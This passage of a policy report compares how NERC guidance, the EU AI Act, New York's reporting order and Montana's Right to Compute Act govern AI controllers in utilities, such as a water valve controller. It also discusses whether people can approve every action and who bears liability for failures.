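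NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. A white paper can't amend a standard, so the binding duties stayed the same. Since then, mostly the level of attention has changed. Texas RE, which monitors compliance in the Texas region, lists AI as a moderate risk in its March 2026 slide deck, *Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends human review of AI recommendations and tells companies to fit AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks.

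### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list doesn't include warehouses or stock ordering.

The outcome therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the EU changed in July 2026. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, covered components that fulfil a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. The valve controller could have qualified on the second ground.

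According to the seventh recital of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition risked covering too much. An AI system now has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for purposes like performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't have one.

So the same valve controller would probably count as an optimiser if the supplier sells it to reduce leakage, but as a safety component if the supplier sells it to prevent pressure surges from bursting the main. The software and the damage it could do might be identical in both cases. This gives suppliers an obvious reason to describe their products as optimisers.

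The Act partly addresses this. A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A utility that bought the "optimiser" and then removed its conventional surge protection, relying on the AI instead, could take on those duties.

The table applies the recital to systems like those in earlier sections, as if each were in use in the EU. Its entries are judgements, because recitals only explain a law. The amended definition in Article 3(14) is binding, and a utility's lawyers should check how it now applies to a system whose failure would endanger people.

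| System | Likely a safety component? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aeration controller, as at Rennes | No | Its purpose is to save electricity and cut emissions |
| Drinking-water dosing controller | Depends on the stated purpose | Cutting chemical costs is optimisation; keeping water safe to drink is not |
| Detector that looks for failing power lines to prevent fires | Probably | It is meant to reduce a danger to people, even though it only raises alarms |
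| Software that predicts transformer failures for repair planning | Probably not | Its purpose is reliability and cost |
| Learned safety gate that blocks dangerous grid commands | Yes | Preventing harm is its whole purpose |
| RTE's zone controllers | Probably not | They use an explicit model that engineers wrote, so they may not be AI under the Act |
| Stock-ordering software | No | Supply chains are not on the list |

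Somewhat oddly, a detector that controls no equipment may face stricter rules than a controller that moves a valve. An older recital in the Act supports this reading. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. The Act is aimed at AI used for protection and largely leaves ordinary control to other laws.

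### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and step in when needed, without approving each change to a valve.

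The utility must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Formal authority is unlikely to be enough if staff can't understand a problem before it becomes serious.

The rules allow controllers that keep learning. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. To avoid a new assessment, the provider would have to define in advance how far the controller may change.

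None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and moved the date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

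Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a controller with a frozen model in mid-2027 could therefore run it for years without having these duties, but might acquire them when it replaces the model.

### New York's reports

New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Utilities have to explain how they use AI and what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by about 16 November.

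This is a duty to disclose, and as reported, it doesn't require the commission's permission before an AI takes control of anything. The type of model is useful to know but is a poor guide to the risk, because a utility could truthfully report "classical machine learning" both for a demand forecast and for a controller that opens valves by itself. The commission would learn more if it also asked whether each system advises or acts, what it can change, and how often its fallback has taken over.

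### Montana's policy requirement

When a "critical artificial intelligence system" wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, Montana law requires the company using the system to develop a reasonable risk management policy (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, 2025). The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. (The statute also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, probably meaning ISO/IEC 42001.) A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

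The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a utility to write a policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline, so it could apparently run the system for months without one. The act also names no penalty and no agency to enforce the requirement.

The act may not even cover the valve. The state's list of critical facilities includes water treatment plants and pump stations, so a valve at one of those might qualify, but one under a street might not. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) also limits "critical" AI to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same phrase for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the infrastructure section would cover almost nothing. The definition also excludes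 AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", and a supplier could argue that adjusting one valve between fixed limits is such a task.

An earlier draft, posted on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, was much closer to what an engineer would want. It required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. Companies would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to test a fallback and review it every year. Legislators cut this back to the policy requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

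Most of the act restricts the government's power to limit private use of computing, unless the limit is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A Montana town that required a private water company to approve each AI action could face a legal challenge under this rule, although the act lists the risk management policy itself as a compelling interest.

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislators, repeats that last point almost word for word, so similar provisions may appear in other states. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* lists New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota among the states considering such bills. New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

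### The same valve under each rule

| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover the valve? | What the utility has to do | Approval of each action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | No | Yes | Limit unapproved control, set thresholds for the fallback, log decisions, assign roles | Recommended, at least for critical decisions |
| NERC standards | Yes | No, but they would cover a similar controller on the high-voltage grid | Employ certified operators, secure the system, authorise software changes | No general rule |
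| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Only as a safety component | Assign trained overseers who can stop it, keep logs | No |
| New York order | Yes | Yes, if the commission regulates the utility | Report the use and type of model twice a year | No |
| Montana law | Yes | Unclear | Write a risk management policy after deployment | No |

The voluntary document is the most demanding. In most of these places, a utility could do only what binding law requires and still put the AI in charge of the valve with no tested fallback and no stop command. Other laws, including those on drinking-water quality, still apply, but they regulate the result and mostly leave the choice of controller to the utility.

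### Whether people can approve every action

The argument for having a person approve each action is that they may know something the AI doesn't, and that somebody is then clearly responsible. The main argument against it is that checking takes too long. AGC runs every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. If each check took 18 seconds, a day's checks would take 216 hours and need nine people working around the clock. AGC would also have calculated nine newer commands by the time each one was approved.

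Approving every valve decision separately would take almost five hours a day, at one decision every five minutes and one minute per check, and few people would stay attentive. Instead, the AI could propose the whole night's schedule at 10 pm, and an operator could approve it in a few minutes. Raising the pressure during a fire can't wait for approval, so a fixed rule should do that automatically, and only lowering the pressure should require a person's consent.

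A rule that a person must approve everything would be unworkable for the fastest controls but practical for many slower ones. For the fast ones, a person can instead approve the limits, the test results and the conditions for switching to the fallback. CISA and its partners allow for this where AI updates control logic, since they suggest safety thresholds that bring a person in when needed.

Critics can fairly object that someone who approved limits in March did not foresee the storm in November. Each approval should therefore name the person who gave it and expire after a fixed period or when the model or equipment changes. Approving limits in advance is still weaker than carefully checking each action, but it is probably better than checking each one in a hurry, given how often people in experiments accepted wrong advice.

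### Who is liable

Courts have had little chance to decide who pays when an AI controller causes a major failure. An AI can't be sued, so the possible defendants are the utility, the supplier, the firm that set the AI's limits and perhaps individual staff.

If an AI controlling a water valve loses a signal and keeps the pressure low, and a warehouse burns down because the hydrants are weak, the owner might recover nothing. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), New York's highest court dismissed a warehouse owner's claim that a water company had failed to supply enough pressure during a fire. The court held that the company's contract with the city did not give the owner a right to sue. The same reasoning could apply if an AI set the valve. Many American utilities' terms of service also limit what customers can claim for ordinary negligence.

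Where a claim is possible, its success often depends on whether the utility took reasonable care. Voluntary guidance can matter because American courts commonly accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves. A utility that let an AI act without approval, thresholds or logs would have to explain why it did not follow the advice of nine government agencies.

In Europe, suppliers may take on more of the risk. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless. The supplier can also be liable for defects that arise through updates or learning under its control. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for business, so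 a utility whose own main bursts has to rely on its contract. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

Contracts may leave the utility with most of the cost of a failure. If a burst main costs $2 million and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of $60,000, the utility bears at least $1.94 million even if the supplier was entirely at fault. Before letting the AI act without approval, the utility should negotiate that cap, check that its insurance covers decisions by an AI, and settle who answers for the model, the limits and the sensor data. It also needs the right to see the supplier's logs, without which it may be unable to prove which of these failed.

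Having an operator approve the AI's recommendations doesn't remove the utility's liability, and it can put the blame on the wrong person. An operator with 18 seconds to review each recommendation will eventually approve a bad one, and the record will show the operator's name, even though the managers who chose that workload had more control over the outcome.
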